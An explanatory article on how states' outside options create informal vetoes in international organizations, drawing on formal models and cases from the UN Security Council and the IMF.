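# Outside Options and Informal Veto Power in International Organizations

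## What is an outside option, and how can it work as a veto?

In the study of international organizations, an outside option is what a state can get by leaving an organization, ignoring it or acting without it. Outside options help explain why decisions in bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, often differ from what a count of votes would predict. A state with no formal right to block a decision may still stop or weaken it because the other members expect that state to leave or act alone if they go ahead. This power is called an informal or de facto veto.

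### How organizations vote

Political scientists usually reserve the term "international organization" for a body with three or more member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. Researchers have catalogued 534 of them, according to an explainer on the political science site Good Authority. The legal scholar Posner writes in *Voting rules in international organizations* that these bodies use "a bewildering variety of voting rules". In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) sorted the rules of 266 organizations into three types, based on whether all members' votes count equally and how easily one member can block a decision.

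Under unanimity, votes are equal and any member can block a decision alone. NATO, the Western military alliance, works this way. In March 2011, Turkey held up NATO's planning for the Libya campaign because France insisted on keeping political control of it outside the alliance.

Under majority voting, each state again has one vote, but an objector needs allies to block a decision. The UN General Assembly and most UN agencies decide this way. Many bodies require a supermajority, a fixed share well above half, for more important matters. The World Health Organization, for example, needs a two-thirds majority to pass its budget.

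Under weighted voting, some states have more votes than others, often based on how much money they contribute, as at the IMF and the World Bank. By the rough count in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), about 45 percent of organizations use majority voting, 35 percent use unanimity and 20 percent use weighted voting.

A formal veto is either a blocking right written into an organization's rules or a vote share large enough to block a decision. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a written right to block resolutions. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and it fails if any permanent member votes against it. The United States has a veto at the IMF because of its vote share. Amendments to the IMF's founding agreement need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States is the only member with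 more than 15 percent.

Founders consider which states will join when they choose among these rules. Unanimity protects members from decisions they oppose, but it makes decisions slow. Majority voting is quicker, but a state that expects to lose most votes has a reason to stay away. Australia was the only developed country among the bauxite producers that set up the International Bauxite Association, and the others accepted unanimity so that Australia would join.

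### Leaving, opting out and refusing

Inside a country, the losers of a vote generally have to obey because courts and police enforce the result, but nobody can force sovereign states to follow a collective decision. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli therefore model voting systems that have to be self-enforcing, meaning that they work only where members find it in their own interest to go along. They add that models that assume enforcement have difficulty explaining why so many organizations require unanimity.

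A state that loses a vote can do several things besides comply. It can stay a member and refuse to comply. It can seek an opt-out, which exempts it from a particular rule but leaves the rest of its membership intact. Denmark, for example, belongs to the European Union but is exempt from adopting the euro. The state can also exit, which means ending its membership.

Leaving an international organization is legally easy. On 20 November 2026 Tajikistan gave notice that it was leaving the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. According to the United Nations' *C.N.506.2026.TREATIES-XVIII.10 (Depositary Notification)* (2026), the treaty requires only a written notification and a year's wait. Where a founding treaty has no withdrawal clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties still allows a state to leave if all the parties agree, or after a fundamental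 change of circumstances. Some lawyers doubt that this covers every case, but the question has hardly mattered in practice. According to the Good Authority explainer, no organization is known to have refused to let a member leave.

Withdrawal clauses are most common where a single state has the least power to block decisions. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found them in 41 percent of founding treaties that prescribe unanimity, 57 percent of those with equal votes and majority rule, and 77 percent of those with weighted votes. They interpret the clauses as insurance for weak states. They quote a US State Department adviser on the founding of the IMF, who thought that small nations' freedom to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the large voters. But a small state's threat to leave is only as strong as its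 alternatives outside the organization, which are often poor.

A state that withdraws also loses the benefits of membership and some of its reputation as a reliable partner, which can affect how investors and other governments treat it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organizations. About half of the states that left later came back. They argue that governments mostly use withdrawal to bargain, leaving or threatening to leave after failing to change an organization from within.

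In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman gave scholars two terms for this, exit (leaving an organization one is unhappy with) and voice (staying and complaining). A threat to leave combines them, since it is a complaint backed by the possibility of exit.

### Four votes to one

A state's participation constraint is the condition that membership must be worth more to it than its outside option. This condition can override a vote, as a small example shows. Suppose five states belong to an organization that decides by simple majority, and four of them want a strict rule that the fifth opposes. The four have enough votes to pass it. The numbers here are invented and represent how much each outcome is worth to each state.

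| Outcome | Each of the four | The fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, and the fifth stays | 10 | 3 |
| Strict rule, and the fifth leaves | 2 | 5 |
| Weaker rule, and the fifth stays | 6 | 6 |
| No rule | 4 | 7 |

If the four pass the strict rule, the fifth member leaves, because it gets 3 by staying and 5 by leaving. Each of the four then gets 2 instead of the 10 that made the rule attractive. If they pass the weaker rule, the fifth stays, because it gets 6 inside and 5 outside, and each of the four also gets 6. The four can work this out before they vote, so they choose the weaker rule. They do so in their own interest, yet the fifth member has changed a decision that it had no formal power to change.

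The fifth would have liked no rule at all even better. That last row is the fallback, meaning what happens if members take no decision or an agreement collapses. All five share the fallback, whereas the outside option is what one of them can get by itself while the others carry on. A threat is credible only if the state would be better off carrying it out than dropping it. If the four know the numbers, the fifth therefore can't hold out for the fallback by threatening to leave over the weaker rule too, because leaving would bring it 5 and staying brings it 6. It can use its outside option to insist on a deal worth at least 5, but not to demand more than that. It would get its way completely only if no weaker rule were available, because the four would then be choosing between 2 and the fallback's 4, and would drop the matter.

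Now suppose the fifth member would lose by leaving, perhaps because it sells most of its exports to the other four. It would get 1 outside instead of 5, so staying under the strict rule, at 3, is better than leaving. It may protest and threaten, but the four can pass the strict rule and get their 10. The fifth member no longer has an informal veto, even though the votes and the voting rules are the same as before.

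The other members may even threaten to expel a state in that position. Slapin (2007), in *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration*, points out that members can sometimes use this threat to make a laggard accept a change. The four in the example could not make the threat convincingly, because without the fifth they would be down to 2.

That 2 matters as much as the fifth's own payoffs. If the strict rule were worth 7 to each of the four after the fifth left, they would pass it and let the fifth go, however well the fifth expected to do outside. So the informal veto works only if the objector would do better by leaving than by submitting, and the others would lose more from its departure than from giving way.

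In real negotiations the four would not know the fifth's payoffs. If they think it will leave under the strict rule with probability *p*, that rule is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p* to each of them, compared with a certain 6 under the weaker rule. They therefore give way once they think departure is more likely than not. The threshold is lower when departure would hurt them more. If it left each of them at −10 instead of 2, they would give way once the probability passed one in five.

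To estimate *p*, the four need to know how often states leave *after a refusal*, which the overall record of withdrawal threats does not show. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that states do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw. If *p* were therefore one in ten, the strict rule would be worth 9.2, and the four should ignore the threat. But the 90 percent includes threats that worked as well as bluffs. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, won lower costs for itself and then withdrew the threat. That episode counts as a threat not carried out, but it is no evidence that the United States would have stayed if the others had refused.

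### Blocking and pushing through

The fifth member used its outside option to block what the others wanted. A strong state can also use one to push through what the others would block. Discussions of great-power influence often conflate these two effects, although they work differently.

A state may want to take military action that other states have the formal power to veto. If it cannot act without them, a veto stops the action. If it can, a veto only means that it acts alone and on its own terms, so the others may prefer to approve a version they have had some say in. Voeten (2001) describes this effect in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, where a superpower's ability to act outside the Council helps it reach agreements that would otherwise be vetoed, though usually not the agreements it would like best.

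That result doesn't directly apply to blocking, because the states that bargain in Voeten's model already have vetoes and don't need an outside option to stop things. The threats also differ. A state needs to be able to carry out an action alone to push it through, but to block a rule, it needs the rule to be worth much less to the others without its participation. A state could be very capable on its own even if its absence would barely reduce the rule's value to the others.

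The blocking effect therefore has to be argued for. The most useful premise comes from *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013), which holds that countries with attractive outside options cannot credibly commit to rules that would severely impair their interests. If the other members understand this and need the country enough, they will tend to soften the rule or shelve it. The five-member example assumed both conditions, but whether they hold in real organizations varies.

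Informal vetoes are also hard to verify because, as Stone observes, an outside option can shape events without anyone using it. When an informal veto works, the strict rule may never come to a vote. The members adopt the weaker one, perhaps with no votes against, and the minutes look the same as if everybody had wanted the weaker rule from the start. Withdrawals and public quarrels are much easier to find, but they mostly happen when the two sides misjudged each other or had nothing left to offer.

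Attractive outside options are also rare. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone thought that only the United States had attractive ways of acting unilaterally, although the members of the European Union could sometimes threaten effectively to leave as a group. This was a judgment about world politics in general, but on a particular subject much depends on who holds the resources the work requires.

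An AI consortium would be a joint project in which several governments own and oversee the development of the most advanced AI. None exists, so what research on other organizations implies about one is theory and analogy. The members of a consortium could agree to a pause, halting that development for a time. A member with a large share of the compute (the specialized chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) might carry on alone, because it would already have most of what the work requires and might expect to pull ahead while the others paused.

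## How does the ability to act alone change a vote in the Security Council?

Under the UN Charter, states may use force against one another only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization under Chapter VII. Because each permanent member can veto a resolution, Russia or China can deny legal authority to any US intervention that isn't self-defence. But the United States can intervene anyway, as it did without the Council's authorization in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. Voeten modelled how this ability changes what the Council agrees to, including when the United States never uses it.

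### Three states on a line

In the model, the possible responses to a crisis lie on a line from 0 to 1. A superpower wants the policy at 0, which might be a large military intervention on its own terms. A challenger, usually Russia or China, wants the policy at 1. An ally wants something in between, here 0.3. All three can veto a resolution. The status quo, which continues if nobody acts, is at 0.8. A state's loss from any policy is that policy's distance from the one the state wants.

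If nobody can act outside the Council, policy stays at 0.8. The superpower and the ally would like to move it towards 0, but any such move would hurt the challenger, which would veto it. The superpower and the ally would veto any move towards 1.

Now suppose the superpower can act alone. It then gets its preferred policy of 0 but loses *cA* for bypassing the ally and *cC* for bypassing the challenger. These losses might include military bases, other governments' refusal to share the bill, or retaliation on unrelated matters. The threat to act alone is credible if *cA* + *cC* is smaller than the distance from 0 to the status quo, because the superpower then loses less by acting than by accepting the status quo. If *cA* is 0.1 and *cC* is 0.3, it loses 0.4 by acting alone and 0.8 under the status quo, so the threat is credible.

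The superpower could also act with the ally and bypass only the challenger. But if the ally insisted on its own preferred policy as a condition of joining, the superpower would lose 0.3 on policy and another 0.3 for bypassing the challenger, so it would rather act alone.

| What happens | Policy | Superpower's loss | Ally's loss | Challenger's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
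| Superpower acts alone | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Superpower acts with the ally, on the ally's terms | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Council agrees on 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The superpower will accept any agreement that is at least as good for it as acting alone, which means any policy from 0 to 0.4. The challenger likes the status quo best of the four outcomes in the table, but if it vetoes, the superpower acts alone and the policy is 0. The challenger and the ally both prefer every policy above 0 and up to 0.4 to that outcome. The bargaining range, the set of agreements that all three prefer to what happens otherwise, therefore runs from 0 to 0.4, whereas there was no such range without the outside option.

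So the challenger may allow a resolution that leaves it worse off than before the crisis talks. It loses 0.6 under a resolution at 0.4, compared with 0.2 under the status quo. Its vote shows only that it expected something worse if it refused.

### Why the superpower doesn't get more

In the model, the agreement ends up at 0.4, the challenger's preferred end of the range, if the challenger is patient, meaning that it doesn't mind waiting for a better offer. The superpower then cannot demand a policy close to 0, even with such a good alternative.

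Suppose the superpower proposes 0.2 and says it will act alone if the challenger refuses. The challenger refuses and proposes 0.4, or slightly less. Acting alone would leave the superpower 0.4 worse off, so it gains nothing by carrying out its threat. Its outside option therefore helps only by letting it credibly refuse proposals above 0.4. A challenger in a hurry would accept somewhat less than 0.4 to settle now.

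Economists call this the outside option principle. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared two ways of predicting a deal. The conventional way takes each side's outside option to be what it gets if talks fail, then divides the gains from agreement. In the example above, that would put the agreement at 0.2, halfway along the range. The paper's own analysis, which follows the bargaining move by move, implies that an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise leave. In the laboratory experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional one.

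In a simpler case, two people are dividing £10 and would ordinarily split it evenly. If one of them can get £3 elsewhere, the split stays at £5 each, because £3 is less than that person already gets. If the same person can get £6 elsewhere, the other has to offer £6 but has no reason to offer more.

Council approval saves the superpower 0.4 in costs compared with acting alone, but it gives back the whole saving in policy concessions, so the other two take the gains from cooperation. The superpower can improve its terms only by lowering the cost of unilateral action, for example by finding bases that don't depend on the ally's goodwill. If *cC* fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the agreement would move from 0.4 to 0.2. The other two do better when bypassing them costs more, and once the combined cost passes 0.8, the superpower has no credible threat and the status quo survives.

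### When the others doubt the threat

When everyone knows the costs, as assumed so far, the three always reach an agreement and unilateral action never happens. Voeten therefore adds uncertainty about how much it would cost the superpower to bypass the challenger.

Suppose the superpower's cost of acting alone is either low (*cL* = 0.3), which makes its threat to act real, or high (0.9), which makes the threat empty. Only the superpower knows which. The challenger can propose 0.4, which the superpower will accept in either case, or hold out for the status quo. If it holds out, policy stays at 0.8 when the threat is empty, but the superpower acts and moves policy to 0 when the threat is real.

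If the threat is empty with probability *p*, settling is worth 0.4 to the challenger and holding out is worth 0.8*p* on average, both measured from the outcome it fears most. The challenger therefore holds out when *p* is above 0.5. In general, agreement fails when *p* is greater than (*cA* + *cL*) divided by the status quo.

When a superpower loses less by acting alone, it gets better terms in an agreement, but the agreement can be harder to reach. If *cL* were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, so the challenger would hold out even if it thought the threat was probably real. A superpower that loses little by acting alone offers little in a compromise, so the challenger gives up little by holding out.

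If the challenger gambles and the threat was empty, there is no intervention. If the threat was real, the superpower acts alone and the challenger gets 0 instead of the 0.4 it could have had. The superpower can't prevent this by announcing that it is serious, since it would say the same if it were bluffing. It has to do something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as sending a large force.

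### Kosovo, 1998 to 1999

Voeten applies the model to the crisis in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia within Yugoslavia, where Serbian forces were fighting ethnic Albanian separatists and driving civilians from their homes. The United States was the member most willing to use force, its European allies were more hesitant, and Russia, which had close ties to Serbia, was opposed. In March 1998 the Council imposed an arms embargo. In September it demanded a ceasefire. Russia voted in favour but made clear that it would veto an authorization of force.

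In October, NATO authorized its commanders to launch air strikes. Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, then agreed to pull back forces and admit international monitors. The Council endorsed the arrangement, with Russia and China abstaining. Russia let through an arrangement it had reason to prefer to a bombing campaign, which is roughly what happens in the model when the threat is believable.

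The arrangement broke down over the winter. After a massacre at the village of Račak in January 1999 and failed peace talks at Rambouillet in France, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March without Council authorization. Two days into the campaign, Russia put forward a draft resolution demanding an end to the bombing, which got three votes out of fifteen.

There were good reasons to think NATO might not act. It had threatened strikes since the previous summer without launching any. Some of its governments wanted a Council mandate first, and President Clinton faced a divided Congress. If Russia concluded from this that the threat was probably empty, refusing to compromise was a reasonable gamble, though it turned out badly.

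However, the same events fit another explanation. Russia's leaders may have been unable to endorse the bombing of Serbia on any terms because their own public would not have tolerated it. They would then have refused even if they were certain that NATO would act. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what Russia's leaders believed in March 1999, which the votes don't show.

The events that followed fit the model more easily. In June, Russia helped persuade Milošević to accept terms, then voted for the resolution that placed Kosovo under UN administration with a NATO-led force. The resolution also reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty, which mattered to Russia and China. But bypassing Russia also did longer-term damage. In their introduction to a volume on the Council, von Einsiedel, Malone and Stagno Ugarte write that the dispute left "lasting scars in Moscow".

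### Votes before and after 1990

During the Cold War, an American intervention against Soviet wishes risked a war between two nuclear powers. In the model's terms, *cC* was very high, so the threat to act alone was rarely credible. When the Soviet Union collapsed, *cC* fell. If the model is right, the Council should then have begun to approve interventions that it would previously have blocked.

Voeten found a change of this kind.

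| | 1945 to 1989 | 1990 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 279 | 8 |
| Chapter VII resolutions | 22 | 145 |
| Peacekeeping operations | 15 | 31 |

The early figures depend on what is counted. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, counts seven Chapter VII resolutions for the whole Cold War and notes that most of the later ones concerned peacekeeping missions, not coercive interventions. The totals in *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) imply 232 vetoes before 1990, including 59 that blocked countries from joining the United Nations and did not concern intervention. Even on the lower count, vetoes still fell from about five a year to fewer than one.

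The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list shows eight vetoes from 1990 to 1998. The United States cast five, mostly over Israel. Russia cast two and China one, and none of those three vetoes stopped a US military intervention.

An alternative explanation is that the great powers disagreed less after the Cold War. Voeten checked this by looking at the General Assembly, where all UN members vote. If governments had come to agree with the United States, it should have won more votes there too. Instead, it was often in a small minority in the Assembly in the same years in which it usually got its way in the Council. This is good evidence that governments had not come to agree in general, but the two bodies vote on different issues. The Assembly spends much of its time on Israel, Cuba and disarmament, where the United States had little support, and a government could easily oppose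 it on those issues and sincerely support it on Haiti.

Abstentions are closer to what the model describes. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution, but dislikes the likely alternative more, has a reason to abstain. China abstained in 1990 on the resolution that authorized war to expel Iraq from Kuwait, and again in 1994 on the one that authorized a US-led force to restore Haiti's elected president. In November 2025, China and Russia abstained on a resolution that authorized an international force in Gaza, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*, and in September 2026 they and Pakistan abstained on extending a force against gangs in Haiti. An abstention alone doesn't reveal the motive, because a government may also abstain when it doesn't much care.

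Vetoes became more frequent again after the 1990s. The *Overview* totals imply 80 vetoes between 1999 and April 2026, or about three a year. Many concerned matters such as Russia's war in Ukraine, where the United States was not credibly threatening to impose its own solution by force, so the model gives no reason to expect agreement.

### Where the costs come from

The model takes *cA* and *cC* as given. If they were zero, the superpower would have no reason to go to the Council, so it matters why bypassing it should be costly. There are two competing explanations, one based on information and the other on legitimacy.

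Other governments can't easily tell whether a superpower's aims are limited, and their citizens know little about whether a distant war is justified. Thompson argues that going through the Council helps with both problems. A superpower that accepts delay and restrictions shows foreign leaders that it isn't pursuing larger ambitions. Approval from a Council whose fifteen members have very different interests is evidence to foreign publics that the war doesn't merely serve one country's purposes. An alliance of like-minded states can't provide the same reassurance because everyone expects its members to support the superpower.

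Thompson's main case is the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States obtained twelve Council resolutions, the last of which authorized force on 29 November. By then Canada, the Soviet Union, and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made Council approval a condition of supporting an offensive. Seeking this approval delayed the United States and limited its freedom of action. It let ships through the blockade of Iraq for weeks while it waited for the Soviets to agree to enforcement. When the Soviets asked for a deadline at the end of January, it accepted a French compromise of 15 January. President George H. W. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the resolutions allowed. In return, almost forty countries sent personnel and foreign governments contributed $54 billion.

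Concessions like these would correspond to 0.4 in the model. They also show that *cA* can be very large when a war depends on bases in the region and outside funding.

Thompson's evidence on public opinion is weaker. About 70 percent of Western Europeans supported the first war against Iraq, while 19 percent of Europeans polled in January 2003 supported the second. But Iraq had just conquered a neighbour before the first war and not before the second, so the absence of a UN mandate can't account for the whole gap. Questions about the 2003 war alone give a better comparison. When pollsters asked whether the United States should intervene without UN approval, supporters outnumbered opponents in only one of thirty European countries, Slovakia. When they asked whether the respondent's own country should take part with Council approval, supporters outnumbered opponents in fifteen. Even so, people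 who imagine the Council approving a war may also imagine stronger evidence for it.

The legitimacy account holds that people support what the Council approves because they think its approval makes a war rightful. Thompson doubts this, partly because in 325 pages of speeches from four Council debates on Iraq in 1990, only one speaker used the word "legitimate" or "legitimacy" to praise the Council or its resolutions. Thompson also notes that many Europeans supported the war but didn't want their own troops in it, and takes this as a sign of calculation. That doesn't follow, because someone can think a war rightful and still prefer that others fight it.

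Voeten returned to the question in 2005 with an account of legitimacy that does not depend on shared moral beliefs. On this view, governments and citizens want reassurance about the consequences of a war, and they treat the Council's decision as a common signal of whether the superpower has crossed a line that others should defend. No state can restrain a superpower alone, and each would rather not try unless the others do too. When the Council refuses to authorize a war, the other states all learn at once that they should resist. This would explain why bypassing the Council harms a superpower even though the Council has no army, and why the harm depends on what other states expect each other to do.

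It also helps with a difficulty in combining Voeten's model with Thompson's argument. If Council members approve an intervention only because the superpower would otherwise act without them, their approval is poor evidence that the intervention is a good idea, and a well-informed public should discount it. But if approval means that the superpower has agreed to limits the other powers can accept, even reluctant approval is informative.

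### Iraq in 2003

The first stage of the Iraq crisis went as the model predicts. The United States said it would disarm Iraq with or without the Council, and in November 2002 the Council voted unanimously to send weapons inspectors back and warn Iraq of serious consequences. France and Russia secured another Council discussion before any decision on force, but no right to block the use of force.

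Early in 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain sought a further resolution to clear the way for war in Iraq. France said it would vote no, Russia also opposed it, and the sponsors could not find the nine votes they would have needed even without a veto. They withdrew the draft on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later.

Doubt about the threat can't easily explain this. By March the United States had well over 100,000 troops around Iraq, and hardly any government thought it was bluffing. The low threshold in the formula might explain a little of it. The US administration expected a short war and a welcome afterwards, so it thought it would lose little by acting alone. It therefore conceded almost nothing, offering extra days of inspections when others wanted months. If *cA* + *cL* is only 0.08 and the status quo is 0.8, a challenger holds out when it sees more than a one in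 ten chance of a bluff.

A more natural explanation is that voting yes was itself politically harmful. In the three-state model, a challenger loses nothing by approving a policy it dislikes, but in 2003, governments whose voters strongly opposed the war would have shared responsibility for it by voting yes. When the best available compromise was barely better than the invasion that was coming anyway, even slight political harm from voting yes left no bargaining range. Refusing also had advantages, since it made the war more expensive for the United States and perhaps discouraged it from doing the same again.

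Acting without a resolution raised the cost of the war for the United States. In March, Turkey's parliament refused to let US ground troops attack from its territory. A Turkish diplomat told Thompson that a resolution "gives us something to work with domestically", and was confident that one would have changed public opinion enough to allow more active support. The United States then struggled to find partners for peacekeeping and reconstruction. *cA* and *cC* already included these costs, but the United States acted on its own estimate of them.

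No resolution authorizing force in Kosovo in 1999 or Iraq in 2003 was vetoed, because no state insisted on a vote that was sure to fail. Veto counts therefore omit two of the clearest refusals to authorize force since the Cold War and overstate how smoothly the Council worked.

### Syria in 2013

Between October 2011 and July 2012, Russia and China vetoed three draft resolutions on Syria's civil war. No credible threat of US military action backed any of them. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and President Obama said he had decided to launch air strikes against the Syrian government. By 14 September, the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to remove and destroy Syria's chemical weapons. The Council endorsed it unanimously on 27 September.

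On the day of the US-Russian agreement on Syria, Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) used Voeten's model to explain the deal. Russia would have preferred no intervention, but a deal in the Council let it influence what the United States did and preserved the authority of a body where it has a veto. The post grouped Syria with Bosnia and Haiti, where the threat of unilateral action led to a UN-authorized response, and contrasted it with Kosovo and Iraq.

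The case is persuasive because Russia's position changed within weeks of the threat. The terms also fit, since they were near the challenger's end of the range. Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons, which was enough to make Obama drop the strikes, but its government stayed in power and the resolution did not authorize force if Syria cheated.

The state of the threat by September fits the model less well. The British parliament had voted against joining the strikes, and Obama had asked Congress for approval that it seemed likely to refuse. Under the model, Russia would have held out if it thought the threat was probably empty. Perhaps Russia rated the risk of strikes higher than American commentators did, or perhaps it had little objection to removing chemical weapons that rebels might capture, and so gave up almost nothing by agreeing. In the second case, the threat mattered mainly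 because it put the subject on the agenda.

### Whose veto gives way

In all these cases the outside option weakens other states' formal vetoes. Russia and China can still veto a resolution, but their veto no longer protects the status quo from a state that can change it without a resolution. These cases are about pushing an action through, so they don't show that a member with most of the compute could block an AI consortium's vote to pause.

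Even a superpower can get around a veto only when it can achieve the result alone. It can bomb a country or enforce its own sanctions, but it can't issue a UN mandate. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal for UN experts to continue monitoring the sanctions on Iran, the Associated Press reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran that February, and by October vetoes had also blocked resolutions to end the war, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). American military power did not help the United States keep the expert panel, because it could not create a UN panel by itself.

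Morocco annexed Western Sahara in 1975, and a UN mission there had been preparing a referendum that never took place. On 30 October 2026 the United States proposed to close the mission the following April and to endorse autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the only feasible solution. Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that Russia vetoed the draft, and that its own proposal to extend the mission for a year got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. The mandate ran out the next day. Russia's veto denied the United States the endorsement it wanted but could not save the mission, which needed a new resolution to continue.

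## How does the United States steer the IMF with about a sixth of the votes?

In the Security Council, the ability to act alone helps the United States get past other states' vetoes. At the IMF, no state has a veto over loans. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes, more than any other member but far short of the half needed to approve a loan. Many political scientists still think that it gets its way there when it cares enough. The best-known explanation is Stone's theory of informal governance, the unwritten practices that modify or replace an organization's formal rules.

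A government that runs short of foreign currency can borrow from the IMF in instalments. In exchange it accepts conditions, such as cutting its budget deficit or selling state companies, and the IMF can stop paying if the government doesn't meet them. Governments usually want fewer conditions, because reforms like these are unpopular. If the United States can steer the IMF, its friends should get easier terms.

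### What the formal veto covers

The formal US veto covers decisions that need 85 percent of the votes. These include amendments to the founding agreement and changes to members' quotas. A member's quota is its core financial contribution and determines most of its voting power.

In 2023 the members agreed to raise quotas by 50 percent. In April 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, still hoped that the US Congress would approve the increase that year, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* notes that the package leaves voting shares unchanged, so the United States would keep its veto. An increase agreed in 2010 took unusually long to come into effect, largely because the US administration and Congress argued over it for five years.

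The United States can use this veto to stop the IMF from growing, but not to block a loan it dislikes or secure one for a friendly country.

### Why the others let the leading state break the rules

Stone distinguishes three kinds of power in an organization. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes, committee seats and other rights that the rules assign. Structural power is having a good outside option whose use would hurt the other members. Informal power is the ability to get results inside the organization by going around its normal channels, for example by lobbying officials before they write a proposal. Using informal power has a downside, usually bad publicity.

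On this theory, the other members tolerate a leading state's informal power because its structural power makes any promise to obey rules that damage it hard to believe. Suppose a friendly government is close to collapse, and the organization's rules allow a loan only on terms that would bring it down. In invented units, the leading state would lose 20 by obeying the rules and 8 by leaving the organization, including future losses. Even if it sincerely promised to follow the rules, it would do better by leaving. A weaker member that would lose 30 by leaving would obey, so the others can believe its promise.

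In the five-state example at the start, the members dealt with a strong objector by weakening the rule. In Stone's account, members instead keep the rule but let the leading state override it when its stakes are very high. In return, weaker states get a larger share of formal votes than their economic weight would give them, and those votes count in ordinary times.

The US vote share is consistent with such a trade, since the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates. But votes at the IMF follow contributions, so the gap may also exist because the United States is reluctant to contribute more. Stone doesn't claim that anyone negotiated the trade, and he thinks such explicit bargains are rare.

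The United States also has reasons to stay in the IMF. The IMF can raise more money than the US aid agency, raise it faster, and lend it without a vote in Congress. An assistant Treasury secretary under President Reagan called it "a convenient conduit for U.S. influence".

The bargain is easier to sustain when members disagree about exceptions rather than the rules themselves. The IMF's large shareholders broadly agree that borrowers should control their deficits and open their markets. They disagree about particular countries that matter to one of them for other reasons. They can therefore let the IMF's staff run most loans without much supervision, which Stone calls conditional delegation. In trade policy, where conflicts of interest are lasting, governments have been more careful, letting the World Trade Organization judge disputes under existing rules but not make new ones.

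### How a loan reaches the Executive Board

Member countries, singly or in groups, elect the 25 directors of the Executive Board, which approves loans. The managing director heads the staff and chairs the Board. The IMF says the Board works largely from papers that management and staff prepare.

Stone (2008) explains in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* how this arrangement favours the United States. IMF staff negotiate a loan with the borrowing government first, and the managing director then puts the finished agreement to the Board. Directors can't amend it, because the borrower has already accepted the terms. They can only approve or reject it, and they almost always approve it unanimously. A state that wants to change the terms has to influence the staff before the proposal exists.

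Most directors are poorly placed to do that. Only the borrower's own representative joins the staff's missions to the country. IMF officials told Stone that directors never receive the briefing papers that set out how far the negotiators may go, or the reports that staff write when they return. Directors said that they never ask for these documents. The secrecy is sensible because a director who knew the staff's lowest acceptable terms might pass them on to the borrower.

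But the United States has other ways of finding out. The US director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips. In the crises in Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea, senior US Treasury officials were involved in the details of the negotiations. The IMF's headquarters is in Washington, and the United States has more diplomats and better financial information than other members. IMF staff call the United States the "G1", a play on the names of groups of governments such as the G7.

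Stone compares the United States to a minority shareholder who controls a company because the other shareholders don't bother to participate. The IMF's other members usually have no interests that conflict with American ones, so they save themselves the effort. France and Britain are partial exceptions, because they have intervened on behalf of former colonies in Africa. When Japan tried to influence the programmes in Indonesia and South Korea, the United States firmly rebuffed it.

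None of this requires a large share of the votes, and a unanimous Board vote shows little about who shaped the agreement. A director who dislikes a loan may also judge that rejecting it would leave a country in crisis with no agreement.

### How much control the others will accept

The leading state can't override the rules whenever it likes, because weaker members will also leave if they can do better outside. Suppose a decision taken under the rules is worth 2 to an ordinary member, and a decision taken over by the leading state is worth −4. If the leading state takes over a share *q* of decisions, membership is worth 2(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 2 − 6*q* on average. A member that could get 0.5 outside will stay as long as *q* is no more than a quarter. If it could get 1.4 outside, it will stay only if *q* is no more than a tenth.

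Stone thought the United States had gone too far by 2008. It had intervened in a series of prominent crises, including those in Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil. In Russia, Ukraine, Argentina and Turkey, US pressure led the IMF to enforce its loan conditions less strictly. This brought temporary relief to unstable governments, but their economic policies eventually failed. Borrowers also resented the political and economic favours the United States asked for in return.

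Many governments responded by building up their own reserves of foreign currency so they wouldn't need the IMF. They kept their membership but stopped borrowing. The IMF, which relies on the interest from its loans, had almost no borrowers left and announced that it would cut its payroll by 15 percent. In the example's terms, these governments' outside option had improved, and the IMF's value to them had fallen.

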